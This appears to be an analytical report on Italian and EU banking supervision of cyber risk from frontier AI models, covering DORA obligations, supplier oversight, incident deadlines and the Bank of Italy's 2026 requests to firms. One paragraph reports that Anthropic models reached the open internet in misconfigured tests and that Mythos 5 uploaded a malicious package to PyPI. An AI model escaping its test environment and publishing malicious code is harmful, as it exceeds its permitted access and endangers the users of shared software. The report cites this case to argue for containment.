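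ENISA got Mythos 5 about five and a half weeks after that date. The timing suggests that the new powers helped, but the Commission has not said so, and the end of the American controls could also explain the access. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already given ENISA its GPT-5.6-Cyber model without needing the same pressure. OpenAI also gave the agency GPT-6 Astra within about a week of release. This willingness may have been as awkward for Anthropic as the prospect of enforcement.

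The Bank of Italy had less to bargain with than the Commission. It supervises financial firms, and whether EU financial law also covers AI developers is a separate question. It could offer knowledge of how banks' systems work and where a release might do the most damage, which a developer that wants banks as customers has reason to value. That might be enough to secure early notice or technical advice, but it was always unlikely to secure access to Mythos while the US government was deciding who could have it.

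### Relying on the company that raised the alarm

Anthropic built the model that worried supervisors, supplied much of the evidence about its dangers, chose who could use it for defence, and sells the product that finds the flaws. A supervisor that takes advice from such a company may overestimate the threat or choose the company's product as the remedy. Angeloni, a former member of the ECB's supervisory board, nevertheless wanted the ECB to lead checks on banks' defences with technical help, from Anthropic if possible.

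Panetta's position is defensible because nobody outside the company knew the model as well. Supervisors routinely ask suppliers about their products, and refusing to speak to this one would have left them knowing less. Relying on the developer alone would be dangerous, but the British institute's tests and ENISA's later access partly met the need for other sources, and Panetta spoke of developers in the plural. A bank's own staff and inspectors know better than any developer which flaws the bank should fix first.

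Using the model also creates a more practical form of dependence. Anthropic keeps customers' data from its Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. A central bank that used one to search a payment system's code for weaknesses would leave a record of them with an American company for a month. Anthropic has been preparing an alternative that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure, and it lets some verified customers opt out in the meantime. The Bank of Italy would have to settle such terms before the first scan, and it can use early contact to do so.

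Banks also need to monitor the model itself. The day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a widely used public software library. A bank that runs such a model inside its network has to limit what the model can reach, even if the developer means well.

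European authorities have started looking for ways to depend less on American companies. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned of this dependence in a notice published in July, according to Punto Informatico. The same month, in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission set out to create regular channels for secure access to advanced models, according to GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The French bank BNP Paribas and the AI company Mistral had begun work on a European alternative to Mythos before ENISA received its offer. A European model would not be subject to orders from Washington, but it would have to find the flaws that criminals can find with the best American models.

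## What EU law requires of banks, IT suppliers and supervisors

DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), requires each bank to set its own deadline for installing a patch. More generally, it prescribes what a bank must organise but mostly lets the bank decide how quickly to act, within what its supervisor will accept. The EU adopted it more than three years before Anthropic announced Mythos. Whether it still works when flaws are discovered faster depends largely on the deadlines and budgets that banks choose.

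The Bank of Italy enforces DORA for the banks it supervises directly, and Article 46 gives the ECB this job for significant banks. Casamassima and Nicotra (2025), in an article on the Italian penalties, nevertheless write that DORA does not explicitly mention the ECB. They correctly add that the two institutions have to work together. For example, the ECB can check compliance during its inspections, while significant banks send their incident reports to the Bank of Italy, which must forward them to the ECB immediately.

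### What the board has to do

Under DORA, a bank's board bears "the ultimate responsibility" for managing its IT risk. The board approves the continuity plans and the policy on suppliers, sets the security budget and decides how much IT risk the bank will tolerate. Its members must train regularly to keep their knowledge up to date. Panetta told the people who run the banks to set up controls, assign responsibilities and spend enough, all of which DORA had already required of them for 16 months.

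With more flaws to fix, a bank's board has to set its risk tolerance in practical terms, by deciding how many hours of interrupted service it will accept to close a serious flaw sooner. DORA requires senior IT staff to report to the board at least once a year on what the bank has learned from tests and attacks, but the board needs to hear about the problem more often than that. A board that received its report in March 2026 might not have received another until four versions of Mythos had come out.

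A bank must also have an independent function that controls IT risk. In a notice issued shortly before DORA applied, Banca d'Italia (2024) allowed firms to place this function within risk management or compliance, but not within internal audit. This spares a small bank the cost of a new department, although it may add to the workload of staff who are already busy.

### Finding and patching flaws

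*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. They are strictest for "critical or important functions", those whose failure would seriously damage a bank's finances, its services or its compliance with its licence. A bank must scan the systems behind these functions for vulnerabilities at least once a week and keep track of their open-source components. It must record each flaw it detects and monitor the repair. It also needs an emergency procedure for patching, deadlines for installing patches and a procedure for when it cannot meet those deadlines.

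A bank with a 30-day deadline could comply if it can justify the delay, given how serious the flaw is and what the system does. That is harder for serious flaws now that a model can build an exploit in hours. Weekly scanning is also slow. If a flaw becomes public the day after a scan, the next scan is six days away. If attackers need two days to build an exploit, the bank is exposed for the remaining four.

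When no patch exists, the most useful rule is that banks must design their network connections so that they can cut or isolate them instantly. This lets a bank contain a flaw while it waits for the supplier's patch, though cutting off a payment system also stops payments. DORA requires banks to assess the risks of outdated systems at least once a year but does not require them to replace those systems.

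### Reporting incidents

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines for reporting a major incident.

| Report | Latest time |
|---|---|
| First notice | 4 hours after the bank classifies the incident as major, and 24 hours after it becomes aware of it |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the first notice |
| Final report, with causes and costs | One month after the latest intermediate report |

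A bank that takes more than 24 hours to recognise an incident as major must still report it within four hours of doing so. Banks get no extra time at weekends for the first two reports.

These deadlines apply only after an incident, which DORA defines as an unplanned event that compromises the security of systems and harms data or services. A newly discovered flaw, however dangerous, does not count as an incident until someone exploits it or it causes a failure. The bank may notify its supervisor of a "significant cyber threat", but does not have to. A supervisor could therefore see a rise in attacks in its statistics without having seen the earlier rise in flaws. The Commission must review by January 2028 whether these notices should remain voluntary.

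If a major incident affects customers' money, the bank must tell them without undue delay. Where applicable, it must also tell customers who might be affected by a threat how they can protect themselves. Warning customers about an unpatched flaw could also help attackers, so the Commission's rules expect a bank to consider whether a fix is ready before disclosing the flaw.

DORA requires the supervisor only to acknowledge a report. The supervisor may also reply with advice and anonymised information about similar threats, which could help other banks that use the same software.

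### Testing

Banks must test all systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. DORA lists suitable methods, including vulnerability scans and, "where feasible", reviews of source code. It does not require any particular tool, so using an AI model is optional. The testers must be independent, and the bank must check that it has fully dealt with each weakness they find.

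Some banks must also hire experts to attack their live systems at least every three years. Supervisors choose these banks based on their importance and risk, and can demand more frequent tests. In December 2024, Banca d'Italia was still choosing which of the firms it supervises directly would have to run these tests.

A yearly test shows how well a system withstood the tools available at the time. Banks can shorten the gap between tests by testing again when a much stronger model appears, and supervisors could use their power over the three-year testing cycle in the same way. But every extra test adds to the backlog of known flaws that need fixing.

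DORA allows banks that share a supplier to take part in one joint attack test only if including the supplier in an ordinary test might harm its customers outside finance or the confidentiality of their data. A supplier that works only for banks does not seem to qualify, even though a joint test of its systems would be especially useful.

### Supplier contracts, registers and shared warnings

Every IT contract must require the supplier to help when an incident affects its service, free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand. For critical or important functions, the contract must also set measurable service targets and give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect the supplier. The supplier must warn the bank of anything that might materially affect the service, and the bank must have a tested plan for leaving the supplier.

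None of these clauses has to include a time limit for patching. The European Commission's rules require a bank to verify that suppliers report at least critical vulnerabilities to it "in a timely manner", but they set no deadline in hours or days. A bank that wants a firm commitment has to negotiate one, most obviously in the service targets. A small bank may have little bargaining power, but a group of banks with the same supplier could ask for the same clause.

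A supervisor can use the register of contracts to find out quickly which banks use a supplier that has a problem. The register is less useful when a flaw is in an open-source component, because it lists contracts rather than the contents of each program. The supervisor would have to ask the banks, which might be able to tell from their own records of components.

Banks may also exchange warnings and technical details of attacks within trusted groups, which can include suppliers and public authorities. Joining is voluntary, but a bank that joins must tell its supervisor. For a small bank with few security staff, this is probably the cheapest way to learn about new flaws sooner.

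### Oversight of critical providers

The three EU authorities for banking, securities markets, and insurance and pensions jointly decide which IT suppliers are critical. They consider how much damage a large failure would do, how many important financial firms depend on the supplier and how easily those firms could replace it. The supplier's "lead overseer" is then the authority responsible for the firms that hold the largest share of its financial customers' total assets.

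A joint examination team helps the lead overseer inspect a provider. Its members come from the three EU authorities and from the supervisors of the provider's customers, so Bank of Italy staff can help examine a provider that Italian firms use. The team can look at how the provider tests its systems and handles attacks. The lead overseer can then make recommendations, including on how the provider rolls out patches.

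The provider does not have to follow the lead overseer's recommendations. It has 60 days to agree or explain why it refuses, and the lead overseer can publish the refusal if it considers the explanation inadequate. DORA's fines cover only failures to provide information, submit to inspections or report on what the provider has done about the recommendations. They can reach 1 per cent of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A provider with annual turnover of €100 billion would pay up to €2.7 million a day and about €500 million in total, or 0.5 per cent of that turnover.

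Supervisors have more power over the provider's customers than over the provider itself. They must tell banks about the risks behind a recommendation, and in a supplementary regulation the European Union (2025) expects them to monitor how exposed the banks are. As a last resort, they can order banks to suspend the service or end the contract. This threat is severe, but hard to carry out if the banks cannot quickly replace the provider.

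The process is also slow. The lead overseer has up to three months after an inspection to make its recommendations, the provider has 60 days to answer, and a bank then gets up to 60 days' warning before its supervisor can order it to stop using the service. That timetable is adequate for correcting a provider's poor patching habits but too slow to help against a single dangerous flaw.

If a provider from outside the EU, such as an American company, is designated as critical, banks may keep using it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of the designation. Inspectors can visit its premises outside the EU only if the company consents and the local authorities do not object.

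### The Bank of Italy's own powers over suppliers

A supplier that works only in Italy, for financial firms active only in Italy, cannot become a critical provider under DORA. This exemption probably covers some of the suppliers that small Italian banks depend on most. DORA lets countries oversee these suppliers themselves, which makes the Bank of Italy's own powers especially important.

Under Italian law, the Bank of Italy can inspect the suppliers of the firms it supervises, require information from them and summon their managers. It can sanction suppliers only in special cases. The contracts that DORA requires strengthen the Bank's position, because a supplier that refused to cooperate with the Bank would also breach its contracts with its customers.

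If a supplier is slow to patch, the Bank of Italy's clearest option is to act through the banks. It can order them to correct breaches, and it can penalise the banks and, subject to national law, the individuals responsible. It can also intervene when a supplier contract threatens a firm's sound and prudent management.

Until January 2025, the Bank of Italy could forbid payment institutions, among other firms, to outsource important IT functions. DORA removed that power. According to the Bank's notice, firms must now tell it about planned contracts for such functions but do not need its approval, and DORA does not specify how far in advance they must tell it.

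Once the yearly oversight plan is in place, the Bank of Italy must agree any measures concerning critical providers with the lead overseer. In January 2025 it told the European Banking Authority that it intended to comply by 30 April with the EU guidelines on this cooperation, according to RPLT's *Newsletter Banking and Finance n.1 2025* (2025).

### Whether suppliers have "similar responsibilities"

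Panetta said that financial firms are responsible for protecting their systems even when they use outside providers, "with the latter sharing similar responsibilities". The first half of that statement accurately summarizes DORA. A firm that uses IT suppliers remains "fully responsible" at all times for meeting its obligations. This holds even when the firm outsources incident reports or compliance checks, and EU oversight of a critical provider does not reduce the firm's responsibility.

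The second half overstates what DORA requires of suppliers. An ordinary supplier does not have to send incident reports to the Bank of Italy or set up the controls that DORA requires of a bank's board. Most of its obligations come from its contracts, so they depend on what each bank negotiated. A critical provider must cooperate with its overseer but does not have to follow the overseer's advice.

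Panetta may have been thinking of more than DORA. Cloud companies, for example, also have security and reporting duties under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, and in that sense their responsibilities are similar to a bank's. But in Italy the National Cybersecurity Agency is in charge of those duties, according to *Decreto Legislativo 10 marzo 2025 n. 23* (2025), which applies DORA there. A bank cannot use its supplier's duties under NIS2 to excuse a failure in its own.

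Under DORA, "fully responsible" means that the bank answers to the supervisor. The bank does not always bear the cost, because it can still claim damages from a supplier that broke its contract, if the contract allows it and the supplier can pay.

### When an AI developer falls under DORA

DORA defines IT suppliers broadly enough to include an AI developer, depending on how the bank gets the model. The definition covers any company that provides digital or data services through IT systems "on an ongoing basis", and the EU's explanatory text mentions software and data analysis.

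| How someone uses the model | Whether the developer is the bank's IT supplier |
|---|---|
| The bank pays the developer for continuing access | Yes |
| The bank reaches the model through a cloud company | The cloud company is the supplier, and the developer is probably its subcontractor |
| The bank downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines | Probably not, unless the developer also provides support or updates |
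| An IT supplier uses the model to check its own code | Probably not, because the developer serves the supplier and not the bank |
| A criminal uses the model to attack the bank | No |

A bank that pays Anthropic for access must therefore check the company before signing and enter the contract in its register, as with any other supplier. The stricter rules apply if the model supports a critical or important function. A tool that summarises meetings probably would not count, but one that decides which payments to block might. If it does, the bank needs inspection rights and an exit plan, and it cannot lawfully accept standard terms that lack the required clauses.

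The June export-control order showed why banks need a plan for leaving a supplier. A bank that depended on Fable 5 for a critical function should already have had a substitute. EU legislators had considered this kind of problem in DORA, which required the authorities drafting its detailed rules to make banks' continuity tests cover, where relevant, political risks in a supplier's home country.

An AI developer could become a critical provider if enough large banks relied on its model and could not easily switch. The lead overseer would then mainly examine the service that banks buy. It would have no obvious power over the issues that mattered most in the spring, such as when the developer releases a stronger model, who gets early access and what safeguards the public version has. Supervisors have to rely on the AI Act, governments or the kind of voluntary contact that Panetta described to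 address those issues.

DORA does not cover central banks, so it does not govern the Bank of Italy's own use of an AI model.

### A flaw in software that forty banks share

Suppose one supplier runs the account system for forty small banks that operate only in Italy. The supplier's engineers search the code with an AI model and find a flaw that would let an outsider read and change customers' accounts. As far as anyone knows, no one has exploited it.

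DORA does not require the banks to report the flaw, because nothing has yet happened to their data or services. The supplier does not have to tell the Bank of Italy either. It must tell the banks only if their contracts require it, and each bank should have checked whether they do. Once a bank knows about the flaw, it must assess the danger, ask the supplier what caused the flaw and how it will be fixed, and decide whether to disconnect the service until then. The banks cannot write the patch themselves. Although each of the forty has its own patching deadline, the supplier will patch their shared system when it is ready, unless a contract commits it to a date.

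Unless a bank sends a voluntary notice, the Bank of Italy may first hear of the flaw after an attack. A notice from one bank lets it use the registers to find the other 39 banks and summon the supplier's managers that week.

The supplier plans to install the patch the following Monday, but attackers get in on Friday night. It warns the banks at 7 am on Saturday. One bank classifies the incident as major at 10 am, so it must send its first notice by 2 pm. Another takes until 8 pm to classify it and has until midnight. If the first bank sends its notice at 1 pm, its intermediate report is due by 1 pm on Tuesday. The 24-hour limit runs from the moment the bank becomes aware of the attack. If the supplier had not warned the banks until Monday, their deadlines would have started on Monday. A bank can prevent such a delay only by setting a time limit for the supplier's warning in the contract.

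If a break-in at an IT supplier affected forty banks, the Bank of Italy could receive forty separate reports. The European Union's *Aggregated reporting* (2025) rules let the supplier send a single report for all the affected banks if they have outsourced their reporting to it and the case meets several other conditions. Each bank would still be responsible if the report were late.

The Bank of Italy could then inspect the supplier and order the banks to correct their failings. When setting a penalty, it has to consider whether a bank was negligent and how far the bank was to blame. A bank that had asked about flaws, agreed a date for patches and prepared to disconnect the system would be in a much better position than one that had signed the supplier's standard contract without asking about flaws.

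DORA requires the contracts to let the banks end them if the supplier has shown serious security weaknesses. Each bank should also have a tested plan for moving to another supplier or bringing the work in-house. But the banks wrote their plans separately, and because the market has few suppliers, many may be planning to move to the same one.

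## What the Bank of Italy did after the speech

On 17 July 2026, seven weeks after the speech, the Bank of Italy called on the firms it directly supervises to strengthen their defences against attacks that use advanced AI. Together with IVASS, the insurance supervisor, it asked firms for a written report by 31 December. It also started a programme of inspections at IT suppliers. Much less is documented about the contacts with AI developers, which had made the news in May.

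### The talks in May and June

Panetta had described the participants in the domestic talks only as national authorities, financial firms and their IT suppliers. That description fits the May meetings in PwC's timeline, which were between large banks and the Bank of Italy and between insurers and IVASS.

The Bank of Italy hosted the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which brings together financial authorities from the seven countries, in Palermo from 9 to 11 June. Such meetings take a long time to arrange, so this one was probably not a result of the speech. But it gave the bank direct contact with officials from the United States, which controlled access to the most capable models. The day after the meeting ended, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

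The clearest record of what the Italian authorities agreed is *Verbale della riunione del 18 giugno 2026* (Comitato per le politiche macroprudenziali, 2026), the minutes of the financial stability committee that Panetta chairs. The heads of IVASS, the pension-fund supervisor COVIP and the Treasury attended, along with the acting president of CONSOB. The National Cybersecurity Agency and CERTFin did not attend, as the committee consists of financial authorities, but either may have joined the other talks.

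One paragraph of the four-page minutes covers AI. In it, the members call it essential for firms to look promptly for vulnerabilities in their systems, including by using AI models that are already widely available. Some of the authorities, which the minutes do not identify, had by then urged the firms they supervise to do this.

This advice was more urgent than Panetta's in May. He had spoken of preparing to use new models once they became public, but the committee wanted firms to start with the models they could already get. Firms also had little choice that week, because Fable 5 was switched off for everyone when the committee met.

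Three days later, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Banche e AI, la Vigilanza frena la spinta dei fondi* (2026) reported that the banking supervisor wanted banks to proceed carefully with AI and test how well it worked in their internal processes, especially where cyber risk was involved. The headline described this as a brake on pressure from investment funds. A bank can follow both pieces of advice, because letting a model search a copy of its software for flaws carries little risk, much less than letting one act on live accounts.

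### What the July communication asks for

Banca d'Italia's *Comunicazione al mercato* (2026), on digital operational resilience and advanced AI models, "invites" the intermediaries the Bank supervises directly to strengthen their risk management and protect their IT systems. These include the less significant banks; the ECB wrote separately to the large banks.

According to DB Formazione's *Cybersecurity e Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), the programme of a training course for financial firms, the Bank of Italy and IVASS asked banks, other intermediaries and insurers to assess how the most advanced AI affects their cyber security. These firms must report by 31 December how exposed they are and whether their safeguards are adequate.

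A small bank might have ten systems that customers can reach online, eight of them run by a supplier. The bank can check its own records to see how fast it patches the other two, but it has to ask the supplier about the eight, as do the supplier's other clients. If thirty banks pass on the same answer, the Bank of Italy learns only how fast one supplier says it patches. Differing answers would mean that some of the banks do not know how their own systems are maintained.

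The course also covers the measures that supervisors want, but it combines the requests of the ECB, the three EU financial authorities, the Bank of Italy and IVASS. The list therefore shows what supervisors as a group expect, not what the Bank of Italy itself asked for:

| Area | Topics in the course |
|---|---|
| Systems | Listing IT assets and ranking them by importance; installing patches properly; several layers of defence |
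| Use of AI | Scanning for vulnerabilities; monitoring applications, access and network traffic |
| Testing | More realistic and complex simulated attacks; regular practice in managing a crisis |
| Suppliers | Checks before signing; contract terms on security monitoring and updates; dependence on a few suppliers |
| Management | Composition of the board; responsibility for data; a review of how much risk the firm accepts |

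Much of this repeats DORA, although the entry on AI goes further. The entry on contract terms could matter a great deal to small banks, which have to negotiate any deadline for a supplier's patches and can now cite their supervisors when they do.

### A later deadline than the ECB's

The ECB gave large banks until 31 October, two months less than the Bank of Italy allowed. In October, il Giornale's *Fisco, conti correnti a rischio per colpa dell'AI* (2026) called the ECB's deadline an ultimatum.

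The two requests also differ in substance. The ECB wanted a dated plan of action. According to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), the ECB also told banks to address without delay the weaknesses supervisors had already found, including in the 2024 cyber stress test. The Italian report, as DB Formazione describes it, is an assessment. A small bank could accurately report that its safeguards were inadequate and still have no date for improving them.

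Small banks should arguably face less strict demands, since they have few specialists and depend on suppliers for many of the answers. The Bank of Italy is taking a similar approach to old bad loans. Panetta said in his July speech to the banking association that it would gradually extend the stricter European treatment of these loans to smaller banks, taking account of their differences. But unlike bad loans, security weaknesses can become more dangerous when a better AI model is released. The extra two months are useful if banks use them to make repairs as well as to prepare the report.

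The deadline was also long enough for the subject of the report to change after July. Mythos 5.2 came out in November, and the joint statement on cryptography followed on 5 December. A bank that finished its report in September would have covered neither, but it still had 26 days after the statement to add at least a list of the systems that might need new algorithms.

### Whether firms have to comply

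The July communication to the market is not a regulation, and the word "invites" makes it sound optional. A bank that chose measures other than the suggested ones would not break the law for that reason alone, but it would still have to meet DORA's requirements.

The Bank of Italy has used the same polite language before. In December 2024, its *Comunicazione al mercato in materia di sicurezza ICT* (2024) invited firms to assess themselves against DORA. Seven weeks later, its *Istruzioni operative relative alle valutazioni previste dalla Comunicazione al mercato* (2025) supplied a form meant to make the answers comparable, and stated that banking groups and individual banks, with some exceptions, "must" complete it.

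The 2026 report is probably compulsory in practice, because Italian banking law obliges banks to send the Bank of Italy the information it requests, and few small banks would want to explain to their supervisor why they ignored a request with a deadline. The invitation to strengthen safeguards leaves more room for judgement. If a bank does too little, the Bank of Italy can use its powers under DORA, and the bank's own report may provide some of the evidence.

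That gives banks a reason to understate their weaknesses, as they had in the DORA self-assessments. A supervisor can reduce the problem by checking some of the answers on site.

### Inspections of IT suppliers

The law firm Bird & Bird reports that the Bank of Italy has launched a programme of on-site inspections of IT suppliers, including those that EU authorities have not classified as critical. The firm says the programme is already significantly affecting suppliers and their financial clients. Bird & Bird sells advice on such inspections, so it has an interest in stressing their effect, but it also says it has helped numerous companies through them.

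These inspections may matter more for small banks than the July communication because they can cover the purely Italian suppliers that fall outside EU oversight. If an inspector finds that such a supplier takes two months to install patches, the delay is a weakness for every bank that uses it, including banks that reported in good faith that their safeguards were adequate.

It is less certain that AI prompted the programme. The Bank of Italy was already inspecting suppliers before Mythos, so the programme may be an expansion of that work. Bird & Bird mentions the new inspections alongside the requests about AI but does not say that one led to the other.

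### How much came from Europe

The July communication followed a series of European steps. On 25 June the European Systemic Risk Board, known in Italian as CERS, adopted a formal warning about the cyber risks of frontier AI, the *Segnalazione del Comitato europeo per il rischio sistemico* (2026). DB Formazione notes that the board rated the risk to the financial system as "severe". Panetta belongs to the board, as do the other EU central bank governors. The ECB then wrote to the large banks, and the Bank of Italy wrote to the smaller ones soon after.

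The Bank of Italy would probably have sent a similar request even if Panetta had not mentioned the subject in his speech. The domestic talks may have influenced what it asked for, especially about suppliers, who had taken part in them.

Two weeks after the Italian communication, the three EU financial authorities issued their own statement. EIOPA's *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026) gives three reasons why AI tools could threaten the whole financial system: the speed at which they find and exploit flaws, attacks on shared infrastructure, and attacks on single points of failure that many firms depend on. For small Italian banks, the last two risks lie with the suppliers that the Bank of Italy had begun to inspect.

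### The October seminar and later statements

Panetta did little to publicise the July request. When he addressed the banking association two days before the Bank of Italy published it, he mentioned cyber security only in passing. He also said that supervision cannot replace a bank's own management and that financial firms remain "the first line of defence". He was talking about misconduct at small banks, but the request applies the same principle by asking firms to examine themselves first.

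The Bank of Italy returned to the subject on 9 October with a seminar in Rome on digital resilience and advanced AI models. Its notice, Banca d'Italia's *Seminario sulla resilienza operativa digitale e modelli avanzati di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), stresses that the participants attended together for the first time. Firms still had 12 weeks to use what they heard in their reports. The seminar would matter most as a follow-up to the May speech if AI developers took part. If only authorities and financial firms attended, it would continue the domestic talks.

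Innovation remained the more common theme of the bank's public speeches. In September, Panetta spoke about it at a conference of the Ukrainian and Polish central banks in Kyiv (*La sfida dell'innovazione*, 2026). In October, Giuseppe Siani, the head of banking and financial supervision, spoke about credit and innovation (Banca d'Italia, *Intervento di Giuseppe Siani al workshop "Credito 2026"*, 2026).

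In November, under the heading "risks and new threats", the bank drew attention to its new survey of IT and security in Italian banks, *Rilevazione sull'IT nel settore bancario italiano* (2026). The survey covers 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it can serve as a baseline. The edition covering 2026 will be the first that could show whether banks changed their spending or defences in response.

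### The May commitments by early December

| What Panetta said on 29 May | What followed |
|---|---|
| The bank was in contact with leading AI developers | No mention in the committee's June minutes or in Panetta's speech of 2 July |
| It was preparing to use new models to protect its own systems and those of intermediaries | The committee told firms to use models already available; the bank's own use is not public |
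| It had opened talks with authorities, firms and IT suppliers | Meetings in May and June, then the July communication and the October seminar |
| It was working with European institutions to apply DORA quickly | Requests to firms alongside the ECB's, and inspections of suppliers |
| Banks should set up controls and spend enough on security | Firms must report on their safeguards by 31 December |

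The Bank of Italy did most where it already had authority and did not need a developer's consent.

The bank's contacts with developers may have produced results that it has not disclosed. A central bank using an AI model to search its payment systems for flaws would have good reason to keep quiet about it, at least until it had fixed them. A developer might also ask the bank to keep its release plans confidential. But the bank could name the companies it talks to, or say whether it has tested a model, without helping an attacker.
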